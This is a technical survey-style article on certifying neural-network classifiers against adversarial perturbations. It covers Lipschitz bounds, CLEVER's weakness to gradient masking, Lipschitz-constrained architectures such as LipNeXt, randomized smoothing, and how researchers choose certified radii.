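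LipSDP and ECLipsE give global constants. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives tighter ones that hold in a small ball around one input. Suppose a neuron's input is 2 at the centre and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.1 it stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so its ReLU stays on and has a slope of exactly 1. When the ball is small enough, fixing slopes this way, layer by layer, brings the bound close to the length of the gradient at the centre, which is a lower limit on any valid bound.

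Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, do something similar for ℓ∞ distance. They treat the gradient calculation as a second network attached to the original and apply linear bound propagation to both, with branch and bound if time allows. Their method works on practical convolutional networks, whereas an earlier exact method could handle only tens of neurons.

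### Why a sampled estimate can overstate the safe radius

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an alternative that takes less computation. It calculates gradients at many random points near an image, uses them to estimate the steepest slope in the region, and divides the margin by that estimate. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* lists CLEVER among verification tools, but CLEVER's score is only an estimate.

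*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how the estimate can fail. If a fragile network is given a first step that rounds every pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255, its outputs on 8-bit images don't change, so it remains as fragile as before. But at practically every random point, a tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. CLEVER then estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited safe radius.

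A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps cover a millionth of each step, a random 784-pixel image has a 99.9% chance of having no pixel on a ramp, and narrower ramps can bring that chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER samples so many points that some will probably fall outside any small region where the gradient is hidden. CLEVER also uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. The paper accepts that layers that round their input remain a concern. This is a reasonable defence of CLEVER on ordinary networks, but a good score could still mean either that the network is robust or that the sampling missed the steep parts.

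### Networks with a constant of 1

A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant cannot help if the true constant is large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. The other classifier, designed to have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, has a margin of only about 0.34, which is enough to certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.24.

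The usual design gives every layer a constant of 1, so the layer product is also 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its operator norm achieves this but can shrink useful differences. If every layer halves the changes in some direction, ten layers make them 1,024 times smaller. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect vectors, which preserves their lengths.

Ordinary training steps make a matrix lose its orthogonality. *Parseval Networks* adds a penalty to counter this, but the resulting matrix is only approximately orthogonal. Later methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 by 2 matrix is a rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small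 rotation at each training step, which takes little enough computation to be used for a network with 2 billion parameters.

Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, divided among four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine the results. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

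ReLU also has a constant of 1, but it erases differences between negative values. Many constrained networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values, so that (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). Sorting keeps every value, so the vector's Euclidean norm doesn't change. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels, which has a similar effect.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is useless if the margin, the correct class's lead over the next highest score, is tiny, so training also has to enlarge the margin. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.141) requires a margin of more than √2 × 0.141 = 0.20. One loss function penalises every training image whose margin is smaller than this. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score equals the highest rival score plus the required margin. If the extra class has the highest score, the image cannot be certified at that radius,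 and ordinary training makes this outcome less likely.

### Whether the limit costs accuracy

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* argues that layer products restrict what a ReLU network can represent. Its proof, which is for ℓ∞ distance, adds up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at each end. In a ReLU network with layer product K, this total is at most 2K. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and the layer product must be at least 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22, so it needs a layer product of at least 11.

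The paper's experiments fit this explanation. On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, penalising the layer product increased the certified region at first, but stronger penalties eventually stopped helping. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the network was too limited to fit them, not that it had memorised them. The paper called for networks that can represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound, rather than for abandoning Lipschitz limits.

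Anil and colleagues provided such networks in 2019, using GroupSort. Sorting the pair (x, −x) puts |x| first, and every layer in this calculation has an ℓ∞ constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil's group proved for ℓ∞ distance that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues add that extending the proof to ℓ2 is not straightforward and that the case of several outputs is still open. They also cite a 2025 proof that ReLU is sufficient if the network has skip connections, which allow it to compute |x| as x + 2 · ReLU(−x), for example.

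These results resolve the theoretical objection, because the restriction came from combining plain ReLU layers with a bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz limit alone need not reduce accuracy either, since scaling down a network's scores can bring its Lipschitz constant to 1 without changing any predicted label.

A network is less accurate when it must also have large margins. Hu and colleagues trained two LipNeXt networks of the same size on ImageNet, one for a radius of 36/255 and one for a radius of 1. The first classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the second 41.0%. Accuracy also depends on the size of the network. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. So some of the lost accuracy still comes from networks that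 are too small to fit the data.

### Certified accuracy at 36/255

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated radius. The table shows ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 reported by Hu and colleagues. Cayley (2021), AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025) are earlier constrained networks. The results in the last two rows use extra training images from a generative model.

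| Network | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among the networks without extra images, LipNeXt is best at 36/255 but AOL is best at 108/255. The extra images improve BRONet by 7.7 percentage points at 36/255, which is more than the difference between BRONet and LipNeXt. LipNeXt's last row comes from a network with 512 million parameters, compared with BRONet's 68 million. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certified 41.2% at 36/255 without extra images, compared with 37.6% for BRONet.

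An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 may look larger than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but it allows far less change overall. In grey levels, the squared changes can add up to at most 36² = 1,296:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | Values that can change within ℓ2 36/255 | Values that can change within ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level each | 1,296 | All |
| 8 grey levels each | 20 | All |
| 36 grey levels each | 1 | None |

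The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the ball with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 extends to 6.1, about 43 times the certified radius. LipNeXt's 81.7% therefore cannot be compared with the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured under attack at 8/255. A closer comparison is the 35.49% of CIFAR-10 images that α,β-CROWN certified at 8/255 for a network in the 2026 verification competition.

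### A known constant from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, however steep, into one with a known constant. Like random ablation, it classifies many altered copies of the image and takes a vote, but it adds noise instead of hiding pixels:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each copy and choose the most common class. Let p be its share of the votes.
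3. Convert p into z(p), the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p.

As Brau and colleagues explain, z(p) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the original classifier was. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The votes fall fastest if the copies with wrong answers lie behind a flat boundary directly ahead, and even then the cloud gets only d/σ standard deviations closer to it. The winning class keeps its majority as long as

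ε < σ · z(p)

For σ = 0.25, a 90% share certifies a radius of 0.32 and a 99% share certifies 0.58.

As with ablation, we have to estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

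*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls smoothing and Lipschitz networks the best current methods for ℓ2 distance. Smoothing works less well for ℓ∞, where *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the certified radii as inherently small. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate would need noise with a σ of at least 0.46, or 117 grey levels, even if all 100,000 votes agreed.

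Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and can certify an image that has an adversarial example. They consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses. The number of runs is a serious objection for any system that has to respond quickly. The error rate is a weaker objection, because software that is supposed to give certain answers can also be wrong.

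Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the published code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. Stopping the calculation of an operator norm too early is one common source of false certificates, and rounding is another. If each of 64 matrices stretched some vector by 0.2% more than it should, the true constant could be as high as 1.14 instead of 1. LipNeXt's training uses low-precision arithmetic, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the system.

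### Text and transformers

The same approach can certify text classifiers if the Lipschitz constant is measured with respect to edit distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's constant under an extended form of edit distance. A single run of the network then certifies that its prediction won't change within a certain number of edits.

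Edit distance can work, for example, with a classifier that gives every group of three neighbouring characters a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Replacing a character affects at most three groups. Inserting one breaks up at most two groups and creates three, while the other groups only shift position. The total therefore changes by at most 3 per edit. Under Hamming distance, by contrast, one insertion near the beginning could change almost every position.

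Transformers are harder because ordinary self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Comparing parts of a sequence by negative squared distance instead of dot product gives a finite constant, but the bound grows with sequence length. Layer normalisation causes a similar problem because it divides by the standard deviation of a list of values. If that is 0.001, small differences become about a thousand times larger. LipsFormer, a modified transformer, replaces both parts. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certifying robustness.

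### Why researchers certify 36/255

Hu and colleagues call 36/255 the widely used radius for Lipschitz networks and 1 the widely used radius for smoothing, without giving a reason for either. A radius chosen for an application would be the same for both methods, because a camera's noise does not depend on how someone proves robustness. The difference suggests that researchers chose radii their methods could certify. LipNeXt's ImageNet results fit this explanation. Its certified accuracy falls from 41.2% at 36/255 to 22.4% at 1, even with a network trained for the larger radius.

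An advantage of a small radius is that its certificates are unlikely to guarantee wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, 36/255 is about a tenth of half the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes, and changes of this size will rarely alter the correct label. But the radius may still be too small for the application. For example, covering 99.9% of images from the camera with Gaussian noise of one grey level requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.226. A radius of 36/255 (0.141) is too small, but 72/255 (0.282) is enough, so the relevant result for LipNeXt would be 68.6% rather than 81.7%.

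One run of a Lipschitz network gives each image its own certified radius, so researchers could publish certified accuracy at every radius with almost no extra work. They would still have to choose a radius for training, because a network trained for radius 36/255 may have lower certified accuracy at radius 1 than a network trained for radius 1.
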